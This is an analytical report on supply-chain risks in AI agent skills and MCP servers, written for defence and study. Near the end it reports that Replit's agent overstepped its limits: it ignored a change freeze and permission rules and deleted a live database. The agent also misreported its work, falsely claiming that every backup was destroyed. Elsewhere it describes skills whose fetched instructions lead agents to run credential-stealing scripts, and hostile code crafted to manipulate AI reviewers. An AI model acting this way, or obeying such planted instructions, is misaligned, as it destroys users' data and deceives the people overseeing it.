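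Repairs still depend heavily on people. Between April and September 2026, Linux developers made 13,562 fixes to older code, three times as many as in the same months of 2025. Beale found that the number of named reviewers rose by only half. The share of fixes with a recorded test fell from 11.8 to 6.9 percent. Fixes can be wrong, as the 19-year leak shows, and historically every 100 Linux fixes needed about 8 further fixes within two years. The fixes of 2026 have needed fewer early corrections than usual, but Beale cannot yet tell whether they are better or everyone is too busy with older code to correct them.

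Attackers can use the same models. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. A tool that has gone years without a reported problem is therefore less reassuring than it once was, particularly if nobody is available to repair it.

AI review of agent skills also lacks an advantage that Carlini and colleagues had. They concentrated on memory errors, which a standard testing tool can confirm, and their model could run the program to check for suspected flaws. No such tool can confirm that the cleanup skill will delete something valuable, because deleting the accountants' tax records is a valid database command and causes no crash.

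## When the software that runs is not what was reviewed: xz Utils, postmark-mcp and brand-landingpage

Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell were accidental flaws in code that anyone could have read. Review can also fail when reviewers correctly judge a tool harmless and approve it, but users then run different code.

### xz Utils and the trusted maintainer

xz Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and a great deal of Linux software relies on it. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as a hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More followed, and according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), they seem fine even in retrospect.

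In 2022, other accounts began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin worked too slowly, and they urged him to hand over control. He replied that he had long-term mental health issues, that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses have never been found anywhere else online, so they were probably fakes created to get Tan promoted.

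If so, it worked. By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024), so Collin had to approve Tan's early, harmless changes but not the later ones.

In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Most of its code was in the project's public repository, disguised in files that reviewers had little reason to examine. The code that activated it was only in the release package, which Linux distributions download and build from. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), states that this code was never in the repository and that the other files are harmless without it. A reviewer could therefore have read every line in the repository without seeing the whole attack. The extra file in the package was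 not suspicious by itself, because release packages often contain files that the repository lacks.

Tan also signed the releases. A digital signature shows who produced a file and that nobody has altered it since. Tan's signatures were genuine, so anyone who checked them would have correctly concluded that the package came from an official maintainer.

### How a slow login exposed the backdoor

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on a Debian Linux system were using too much processing power. He reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz Utils and 0.3 seconds without it. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then traced the problem to the xz project itself.

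Freund alerted Debian privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day, about five weeks after the first harmful release. By then, few Linux distributions had adopted the new versions, most of them only in pre-release editions. On the systems it targeted, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands remotely without logging in.

Open source helped, because Freund could investigate the code himself. But Freund, who describes himself as "not a security researcher", started from a symptom, and there is no sign that anyone found the backdoor by reviewing Tan's changes. Other people had seen symptoms earlier, when Red Hat's versions of Linux began producing the same memory errors on 4 March. Users were relying on Tan to explain the errors, which Tan's own backdoor had caused, and four days later Tan published a supposed fix that *Timeline of the xz open source attack*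 calls an effective misdirection.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email for other software, and the company behind it publishes an MCP server so that agents can use it. In September 2025, a developer copied this server's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi, a security company, reports that the copy worked normally for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email that went through the tool. Those emails could include invoices and password reset links.

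There is no doubt that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16, which OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, also records. The scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi, which sells a product that detects this kind of change, starts from 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that a fifth were in active use, and estimates that about 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. One person or automated system can download a package many times, so downloads don't show how many users it had.

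Koi also describes people coming to trust the tool over months before its developer betrayed that trust, but the dates do not fit that account. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version to 17 September. If both dates are right, the tool was clean for about two days. People probably trusted it because it had the name and code of Postmark's real project, and perhaps because the developer's GitHub profile was full of legitimate work.

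npm lets people publish without a prior review, so the developer had no approval to get around. But suppose a registry had reviewed version 1.0.15. An expert could have read all of it, found a working email tool, and honestly approved it. If the registry attached its "reviewed" label to the tool's name, version 1.0.16 would have inherited the label.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. Koi points out that the deletion did not stop copies already installed from forwarding their users' email.

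### brand-landingpage and the page that changed

In June 2026, the security firm AIR described a test that did not require changing a skill's files. According to The Hacker News, AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which helps people design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill included an instruction for the agent to follow setup steps on an outside website that AIR controlled. At first, the site led to Stitch's genuine documentation.

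AIR submitted the skill to a repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, and the repository accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR changed the outside page to include instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached.

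AIR says there were about 26,000, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. All of this rests on the word of AIR, which was about to launch its own marketplace of managed skills and promoted it at the end of its account of the test. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the 26,000 figure, but Sequoia is an investor in AIR and offers no separate count.

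Public records confirm that the skill spread. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), the skill's page in a large registry, places it in the repository wshobson/agents and shows that it first appeared in the registry on 2 May 2026. The press reports do not name the repository that accepted AIR's skill, but wshobson/agents' *Agentic Plugin Marketplace* also gives a total of 156 skills, so it is very probably the same one. The listing shows 39,900 installs, which is compatible with AIR's figure but does not confirm it, because the registry counts installations, not agents that then followed the link.

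### What the record shows of the review

The repository took a few days to accept the skill. Nobody has reported who reviewed it, what they checked or whether they opened the link. The repository offers a tool for scoring the quality of skills, which can include 50 to 100 simulated runs, but it is not known whether anyone used it on this skill. Even if someone had, an agent that followed the link during those first days would have found genuine documentation.

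The automated review is better documented. On 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub, whose audits skills.sh publishes, reviewed a skill of the same name under a different account. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) passed that skill, described the outside site as "the vendor's domain" and called the installation step a standard procedure. On 2 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub audited the copy in the popular repository, noted that the skill ran commands and installed outside software, and rated it "SAFE".

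Reviewers could have avoided a mistake in the April verdict by checking who owned the site, which belonged to AIR, not Google. That check would have been enough to reveal a problem that day, without anyone having to predict that the page would change. But it would not have helped if the link had led to a genuine site that later changed hands or was hacked.

This weakness was already known in June. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that Anthropic's documentation had warned about skills that fetch outside content, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. It also reports that another security firm, Trail of Bits, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks before AIR published.

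### Cloned skills that turned harmful in July 2026

Criminals soon used a similar delay against real users. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in which an attacker copied the whole public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to an account with a nearly identical name. On 5 July, when the copied skills were still identical to the originals, skills.sh began to show installs for them, including 2,264 for one skill.

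The attacker added harmful code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July and changed the skills on 11 July. From then on, the skills' setup instructions led agents to run a program that collected passwords and access keys. On 11 July the family ranked eighth on the registry's list of trending skills, and six of its skills together showed 46,600 installs.

By 2 August, the install counters for the whole family totalled more than 1.7 million. One user could account for several installs, because many of the skills referred to one another and shared a repository. Zenity does not know how many people the attacker robbed. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that users still have to delete their installed copies by hand.

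The attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI, Python's main public package registry. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the harmful skills stayed up for three weeks. Two packages are a small sample, but the large difference suggests that far fewer people or systems were checking skills for harmful changes.

A reviewer who approved the skills on 5 July would have been right about every file. By 8 July, the repository contained harmful code outside the skill files, so a reviewer who read only those files would have judged them correctly but missed the harmful code.

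### An approval has a scope and a date

In each of these cases, an approval could have been correct when given but useless to the person who relied on it, because an approval covers only particular files at a particular time. Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use", where someone uses a thing that has changed since it was checked as if the check still applied.

Trust tiers make this problem worse when they attach to a name, a publisher or a repository. If one update in 1,000 adds something harmful and a skill is updated weekly, the skill has about a 5 percent chance of becoming harmful within a year, even if the first review was perfect. Its label will not change. The rate is invented, but any rate above zero leads to the same risk over enough updates.

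*OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, a list of security risks by Huang, Sheriff and colleagues from the non-profit OWASP community, calls this "update drift" and rates it medium. It recommends pinning each skill to a version that cannot change and checking the fingerprint of its files.

### How Docker pins an approved version

Docker's catalogue of MCP servers pins every server that Docker builds itself by naming one commit, a saved state of the project's code, in the server's entry. A commit's identifier is calculated from its contents, so changing even one character produces a different identifier. A label such as "latest" doesn't give this protection because it refers to whatever is newest. Version labels can also be unreliable, because a project can delete one and attach it to different code. Docker's automated checks reject any new entry for a Docker-built server that lacks a valid pin.

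Docker then builds the server from that commit. This step is as important as the fingerprint because the trigger in xz Utils and the extra line in postmark-mcp were in the published packages but not in the official public source. A catalogue that pins the official source and builds from it never uses those packages.

The finished server carries Docker's digital signature and a record of the commit. A user can check that the package comes from Docker and see which code Docker says it used. As with Tan's releases, the signature is evidence of the package's origin but not of the code's safety.

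### Reviewing each update

Pins alone would leave users on old versions, so every night Docker's software checks the original projects for newer code and, if it finds any, opens a pull request to move the pin. Two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, review the incoming changes, write a report and assign a risk label. Critical findings block the update, high and medium findings produce a warning, and lesser ones pass.

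The AI reviewers are themselves a risk, because hostile code can contain text designed to make them approve it, leak secrets or tamper with the review. Docker therefore treats them as untrusted and runs them in an isolated container, on a copy of the code that they cannot change. They have no access to passwords or direct access to the internet, and Docker keeps only two files of their output, the report and the list of labels.

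This protects Docker's systems if an attacker manipulates a reviewer. It does not stop the manipulated reviewer from writing a favourable report, which may be all the attacker wants, so people have to make the final decision. In December 2025, Docker said that staff were reading the reports, but that it planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. That would save a great deal of work, but it would remove the main protection against a manipulated reviewer.

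The postmark-mcp backdoor illustrates the case for automated checks. If the reported dates are right, the package's developer published 15 clean versions in about two days, and few volunteers would have read them all. The harmful change was a single line that should have stood out in a comparison with the previous version. Docker cites the backdoor as a reason to examine how a tool behaves, because traditional scanners concentrate on problems such as known vulnerabilities and coding errors.

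Many updates are much larger. A sample report that Docker published covers a single update of 23 commits to a toolkit for the payments company Stripe. The commits reorganised folders, removed old code and added new packages. One extra line would be much harder to notice in an update of that size.

Docker reported that its AI reviewers had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. This is an encouraging sign for the servers it had checked, but it does not show how well the reviewers detect malicious code, since the result would be the same whether there was none or they had missed it.

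Docker reviews servers from both known publishers and the community, and labels the two differently. Those labels could have helped people tell Postmark's own server from the copy, but they would not have protected anyone from Jia Tan, who was an actual maintainer of xz Utils.

### Which attacks a pin would have stopped

Whether pinning would have worked depends on what somebody pinned, and when.

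| Case | What changed | Would a pin have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | The release package differed from the public source | Yes, with a pin to the public source and a build from it. No, with a pin to the harmful package |
| postmark-mcp | A later version added a harmful line | Yes, for anyone who stayed on an earlier version |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | The skill files changed on 11 July | Yes, for anyone who stayed on the earlier skill files |
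| brand-landingpage | An outside page changed | No |

Arch Linux adopted the safer method for xz Utils as soon as the news was out, switching on 28 March 2024 to building the program from the public repository instead of the release package. This removed the trigger but could not have removed anything harmful that Tan had put in the repository. In February, for example, Tan had made a small typo in the public source that disabled a protective feature, and a pin would have preserved it. The records list Collin as the committer of that change, and he may have missed the error.

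An attacker can also try to persuade people to update their pinned versions. Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version of xz Utils adopted, and later filed a request with Ubuntu. On 25 March, an account with almost no other history asked Debian to adopt the second harmful release, and Debian did so two days later. Pinning is better than letting updates arrive unnoticed, because somebody has to decide to update. But if nobody reviews the new code, that decision may depend on who asks most persistently.

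Pinning a tool to one version preserves a reviewer's assurance only if the reviewer read that version. Microsoft's *Plugin Marketplace*, part of the documentation for one of its agents, explains that each installed plugin stays at the commit that was current at installation unless the user turns on automatic updates. This guards against later changes, but a user who installed the cloned Paperclip skills on 12 July under the same rule would have pinned the harmful version.

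Pinning a tool to an approved version also leaves users with that version's vulnerabilities until somebody approves a fix. Docker's nightly check shortens the wait, but a registry that pins tools without a similar process could leave its users exposed for years.

### Content that an agent fetches later

brand-landingpage would have passed any fingerprint check, because AIR changed only the page behind the link. A pin on the skill covers the web address, since the address is part of the file. It does not cover what the agent finds there.

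Docker's update reviews would also have had trouble with brand-landingpage. A reviewer without internet access can flag a link as suspicious but cannot read the page it leads to. Internet access would not have solved the problem, because the page was still genuine when the scanners passed the skill. The reviewer would have had to reject the skill because of the link alone.

A stricter registry could require authors to copy setup instructions into the skill's folder, where the pin would cover them. It could instead store a fingerprint of the outside page and have the host application stop if the page changes. Either method would have blocked AIR's change, but the copied instructions would become outdated, and the fingerprint would fail after every harmless correction to the page. Outside software packages need the same treatment. Pandey and colleagues found that nearly all skills that use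 such packages leave at least one package's version unpinned, so pinning the skill's folder does not pin everything the skill will run.

Neither method works for content that is supposed to change. An agent that reads email, searches the web or queries a database needs current information, which nobody can review in advance. The Hacker News advises readers to assume that any outside instruction an agent fetches runs with the agent's own access, and to keep that access to a minimum.

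Suppose the cleanup skill consults a shared web page that lists the tables the agent must never delete. The reviewers find the accountants' tax records on the page and approve the skill, and Docker's method pins every file in it. A year later, someone tidying the page removes the entry for the tax records by mistake. The agent deletes the records that night, even though every file in the skill still matches its approved fingerprint.

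## Public registries of agent skills: how many entries are harmful and what checks catch

Pinning a skill helps only if the pinned version is harmless. The large public registries rely mostly on scanners and don't require anyone to read a skill before it is listed. Several research groups have tried to count the harmful skills in these registries.

### How a skill gets into ClawHub and skills.sh

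ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill there, and ClawHub stores the files and serves them to users.

skills.sh has no publishing step. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, it lists every public skill that people install with Vercel's command-line tool and ranks the skills by installs. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, explain that a skill enters the catalogue when someone installs it with usage reporting switched on, so a user can add a stranger's skill without meaning to. In March 2026, they counted 18,412 skills on ClawHub and 86,800 on skills.sh.

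skills.sh also keeps no copies of the skills, and its tool downloads them from GitHub each time. If the owner of a repository renames their GitHub account, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and put different files at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed to this on skills.sh and a smaller registry, SkillsDirectory. One of them had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the abandoned names themselves to keep attackers out.

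### What changed after February 2026

In early February 2026, researchers reported that attackers were uploading malicious skills in bulk. The first campaign described in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) involved a little over 30 skills. Li and colleagues later reported that a February campaign in one major registry involved at least 1,184 skills.

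OpenClaw responded within days. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported on 9 February that ClawHub had begun checking skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub calculates a fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the skill isn't there, an AI-based tool analyses the whole folder. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged "benign", adds a warning to "suspicious" ones, and blocks downloads of "malicious" ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, which would help with skills that change after approval.

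OpenClaw said at the time that the scan ran after publication and suspicious skills stayed available. ClawHub also hosts plugins, a separate kind of package, and OpenClaw now keeps new plugin releases off the public installation pages until the automated checks finish.

ClawHub has since added two more checks, NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector and ClawHub's own AI-assisted system, ClawScan. According to ClawHub's *Security Audits*, the checks mainly assess whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. The skill then gets a status such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", where "Pass" means the checks found no visible issue above low risk. A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has when used as intended.

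Human moderators mostly act after someone complains. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* asks users to report malicious or misleading listings, and moderators can hide a skill or ban its publisher. Users who find an accidental vulnerability in a skill have to report it to the skill's author instead, because ClawHub does not maintain other people's code.

skills.sh uses scanners from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, a skill flagged as malicious disappears from the rankings and search results. Someone who goes straight to its page sees a warning, but can apparently still install it.

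In both registries, then, a community skill with no warning has usually passed some scanners, and there may be no human reviewer at all.

### Seven counts from five surveys

*Agent Skills in the Wild* reported the best-known figure for harmful skills, 26.1 percent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk reported 13.4 percent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16 percent. *MalSkills* (2026), a survey of seven registries, and the survey by Pandey and colleagues help explain why these figures differ.

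| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | How it decided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp | Any of 14 risky patterns | Fixed rules and AI models | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub | At least one critical issue | Fixed rules and AI models | 13.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 from skillsmp and ClawHub | Signs of malicious intent | AI models, with a trial run of nearly every skill | 5.4% |
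| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | The same 31,132 | Patterns rated high in severity | Fixed rules and AI models | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Confirmed malicious skills | People checked some of the flagged skills | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 from seven registries | Confirmed malicious skills | People checked all 620 flagged skills | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp | Confirmed malicious skills | Trial run of suspects, then two reviewers | 0.16% |

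The share of skills reported as harmful falls as researchers require more proof. The highest and lowest figures come from the same two registries, one month apart, and four researchers worked on both studies. The skills can't have changed that much in a month, so nearly all of the difference must come from what the researchers counted as harmful.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* uses "vulnerability" for three things that its method could not tell apart: malicious code, careless code, and features that someone could misuse to do damage. A skill can count as vulnerable because it doesn't specify the version of a package it uses. The 5.2 percent figure is the share of skills with high-severity patterns, though it is often read as the share that are malicious. The researchers rated each pattern's severity in advance and never judged the intent behind individual skills. One high-severity pattern is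 downloading a script from the internet and running it, which many legitimate installers do.

The 13.4 percent figure combines the results of three detectors, for deceptive instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. The download detector alone flagged 10.9 percent of the skills. It reacts to unfamiliar websites and GitHub users, so it can flag a skill just because its author is new.

Three of the figures (1.9, 0.27 and 0.16 percent) are shares of skills confirmed to be malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, so the true number was probably higher. They also counted skills that ClawHub had already removed, and they studied ClawHub during a wave of attacks. Their figure is therefore hard to compare with the other two.

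### How firm the figure of 157 is

Liu and colleagues first searched skills for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, for example by connecting to an undocumented address. Two researchers then examined those 762 independently and found that most were harmless, including tools for testing security. The registries removed all 157 skills that the researchers reported.

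Each trial run lasted at most 60 seconds, so it would have missed an attack that waited longer. The researchers therefore checked 413 of the 4,130 suspected skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 percent were malicious. That suggests about 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the share of malicious skills to 0.24 percent.

Another 93 percent of the rechecked suspects contained code that had not activated during the trial, and it is unclear how much of that code was harmful. If one in ten of those skills was malicious, the total would be about 620, or 0.6 percent of the original sample. The count could also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked 157 skills, apparently the same set, and confirmed only 95, or 0.1 percent of the sample.

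An estimate that 0.1 to 0.6 percent of entries were harmful seems reasonable for these two registries in January 2026, but the rate isn't stable, because one person with a script can double a registry's count of harmful entries in an afternoon. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54 percent of the 157 harmful entries. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86 percent told the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first.

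A more basic limitation in assessing destructive permissions is that neither the 14 patterns in *Agent Skills in the Wild* nor the nine categories that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used include deleting a user's data. Pandey and colleagues flagged 17 listings for a destructive operation, but they treat that as a minimum, since half of the listings showed signs of being able to run system commands and any of those listings could try to delete something.

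### Whether popular skills are safer

A user rarely picks a skill at random, so the share of harmful listings may overstate the danger if people mostly install the good ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer some support for this. In a report dated February 2026, which they circulated more widely in May, they compared the 100 most used skills on skills.sh with everything on ClawHub:

| Finding | skills.sh, top 100 | ClawHub, all |
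|---|---|---|
| Deceptive instructions | 0% | 2.6% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% |
| Unsafe handling of passwords or keys | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Use of outside content that anyone could tamper with | 9.0% | 17.7% |

They suggest this fits the idea that community curation and popularity bring better skills to the top. But they warn that they did not scan all of skills.sh, which makes the registries hard to compare. The two samples differ in both popularity and registry, and either could explain the gap. A fair test of popularity would compare popular and unpopular skills within one registry.

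The zeros are also weaker evidence about malice than they look. If skills in the top 100 were malicious at the 1.9 percent rate the researchers confirmed on ClawHub, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 15 percent of the time.

Comparisons within a registry show much smaller differences. On skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 19.3 percent of all skills and 16.2 percent of those with more than 1,000 installs. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to examine the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The system gave 30.4 percent a "conditional" verdict, meaning it had found something a person should check. That share stayed between about 20 and 35 percent in each group of 100 skills by download rank.

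Guo and colleagues conclude that the audit "decisively refutes" the assumption that popular skills are secure. They report that over 90 percent of popular skills failed, but most of the skills they count as failures had passed with minor findings.

The verdicts also depend heavily on which model does the judging. When eight models judged the same 20 popular skills, the share each marked "conditional" ranged from 5 to 45 percent.

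Flag rates can also hide how malice varies with popularity. If fewer than one in 100 skills are malicious and scanners flag 20 or 30 in 100, nearly all flags concern something else, so malice could fall sharply among popular skills without visibly changing the overall flag rate. The survey by Pandey and colleagues is more useful here because it scored intent separately. As popularity rose, it found no trend in malicious intent on skillsmp and a modest decline on ClawHub. It also found that popular skills tend to be more powerful. The share with a medium or higher level of exposure, or a specific risk finding, rose from 62 percent in ClawHub's least downloaded group to 70 percent in its most downloaded.

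Popularity can filter out bad skills only if users notice the harm and report it, but a user may never trace stolen passwords to the skill that copied them. Ranking skills by installs also brings the leading skills more attention, and therefore more installs. Attackers can pay for advertising too, as AIR did for brand-landingpage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills reach significant download counts before they were removed, and advise against treating popularity as a sign of safety.

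### Why most warnings are false alarms

By March 2026, scanners had flagged 46.8 percent of the skills on ClawHub and 23 percent of those on skills.sh. If the surveys of confirmed malicious skills are even roughly right, most of the flagged skills were not malicious.

Even a scanner that rarely misses an attack can flag far more harmless skills than malicious ones. *MalSkillBench* tested a scanner from the software company Sentry on a mixture of real and generated skills. It caught 98.4 percent of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones, about 23 percent of the harmless total. In a registry of 10,000 skills, 30 of them malicious, a scanner with those error rates would flag nearly all of the 30, along with about 2,300 harmless skills. Only about one flagged skill in 80 would be malicious.

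Scanners also differ in which skills they flag. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one and just 33 by all five.

The researchers then tested whether a skill's surrounding project could explain a scanner's warning. A skill that reads passwords looks alarming on its own but makes sense as part of a password manager. They drew a random sample of skills that two scanners had both rated as risky and had an AI model compare each one with the documentation and some of the code in its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious.

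This is good evidence that many warnings are false alarms, but it does not show that the other 2,872 skills were harmless. The 15 were cases where the repository itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in a respectable-looking project could pass. For example, an attacker copied the whole Paperclip repository in July, and that copy would have looked largely respectable. The model also read at most three code files per project and at most 100 lines of each.

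Two researchers set out to check 20 of the flagged repositories by hand, and both judged the 18 that were still online to be benign. With a sample that small, up to about 15 percent of the flagged repositories could still have been harmful. The study left out ClawHub's skills because they had no GitHub repository to compare them with, so it does not measure how many of the warnings there were wrong.

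### What scanners miss

False alarms are easier to study than misses, because researchers can start from the list of flagged skills. To find misses, they have to examine skills that no scanner has flagged, almost all of which are harmless.

Running a different scanner can find malicious skills that a registry's own checks missed. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, three registries that already used security checks. The researchers confirmed them by hand, although the registries had not yet responded. Their scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and 400 of those were malicious, so a scanner can be useful even if it flags less than 1% of the skills it checks. Nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

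Attackers can also exploit a scanner's limits. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that ClawScan and VirusTotal had both missed a skill on ClawHub whose author had made a file that exceeded their size limits. The scanner in *Agent Skills in the Wild* missed 11 of 63 risky skills in a test, including some that assembled a web address from fragments, described a harmful action in innocent words, or waited for a certain condition before acting. Of the 131 malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 82 hid the attack behind a harmless cover story.

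Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical detectors caught 90 to 100 percent of the confirmed malicious skills. But they had found those skills by checking what their own scanner flagged, so the test could not include any skill that the scanner missed entirely. They also report no false alarms among the top 100 skills on skills.sh, which they assumed were legitimate.

The most direct evidence on missed threats is more reassuring. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from the 5,971 their system had judged benign. Reviewers read every file and found no threats, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2.1 percent. The system could still have missed up to about 125 threats, compared with the 338 skills it flagged. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, only 84 percent received the same verdict.

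### What "NVIDIA-Verified" certifies

NVIDIA attaches its "NVIDIA-Verified" label to a much longer process than a scan. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out these steps:

1. SkillSpector scans the skill for risky behaviour, and the author fixes any high-risk findings or records why they are acceptable.
2. A second check looks for skills in the catalogue that already do the same job.
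3. Agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill, to measure whether it helps.
4. The author completes a "skill card" that names the owner and explains the skill's purpose and risks, and someone reviews it.
5. NVIDIA signs the folder, so that users can check that they have the version that went through the process.

NVIDIA also expects reviewers to be able to answer specific questions before approval, such as whether the skill's permissions go beyond what it needs. This is far better than a bare "reviewed" label. The signature directly addresses one of the four meanings a user might read into such a label, that the version is the same, if the user or the host application checks it. The scan and the reviewers' questions provide some evidence about vulnerabilities and malice.

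The label is weaker evidence that an agent will use the skill safely, because the trial in the third step measures whether the skill improves the agent's work on tasks the author supplies. The author of the cleanup skill would probably write tasks involving old test tables. An agent that deleted those tables and freed the disk space would score well, but the trial would not test what it does with the accountants' tax records.

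An accepted finding is another reason to read the report behind the label. If the scan flags the cleanup skill's delete commands, its author could reasonably record that deletion is the skill's purpose, and the skill could earn the label with those commands unchanged.

NVIDIA describes the steps but gives no figures for how often they stop a harmful skill. The label is also easy to confuse with two weaker signals. One is ClawHub's SkillSpector scan of its skills, which is only part of the first step. The other is the trusted status Hermes Agent gives NVIDIA's repository, which is based on the publisher, not the checks.

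### Why "scanned" does not mean "vetted"

A clean scan means that a particular program, on a particular day, found nothing it was built to flag. Most people would take "vetted" to mean more than that: someone competent had examined the skill and judged it suitable. The value of a clean scan depends on the program's detection rate, but a registry could call its remaining skills "vetted" after using either a good scanner or a poor one. In the registry with 30 malicious skills out of 10,000, the Sentry scanner would probably miss at most one. ClawHub's early rule-based scanner, which caught 66 of 886 malicious skills in tests, would miss about 28.

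Even the better scanner may perform worse against a new attack. Snyk has released its scanner to the public, which helps honest authors but also lets an attacker revise a skill until it passes.

OpenClaw does not let publishers tag their own skills as "verified", "trusted", "official" or "audited". However, ClawHub calls its own automated checks "security audits", a term that many users will associate with a specialist reading the code. ClawHub does state that the checks are no guarantee and that a "Pass" does not replace the user's judgement, particularly for tools that can edit data or run commands.

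A more accurate label would give the scanner, the date and the version, and show whether a person had read the files. ClawHub's separate risk level is also worth copying, because it could warn users that the cleanup skill can delete a database even though the skill's description matches its contents.

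## Replit and Amazon Q: destructive actions through official products

Registry checks look for problems with a tool, and they would probably have found none in two of the best-documented cases of an agent deleting live data. Both agents were mainstream commercial products, and the commands they ran worked as intended.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his online community for people who run software businesses. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which, according to SaaStr, held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

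The agent had clear instructions not to do this. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a rules file in the project required the agent to get explicit permission before changing anything and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on all changes. He says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, though accounts differ on what they were about. SaaStr connects them to the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him on them just after describing how the agent had filled a database with 4,000 invented people.

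During the freeze, the database appeared to be empty, and the agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command developers commonly use to make a database's structure match an app's code. When Lemkin asked why, the agent said it had "panicked". The language model wrote this explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of what caused the action, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes.

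The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't get the data back. By 19 July he had found that this was false, because Replit's rollback feature worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said rollbacks covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work and said the app was only a demonstration, although the data in it was real.

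A reviewer could have read every line of the command and correctly approved it. The danger was that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, so a routine development command could reach live records. Someone reviewing Replit's whole platform might have objected to the shared database.

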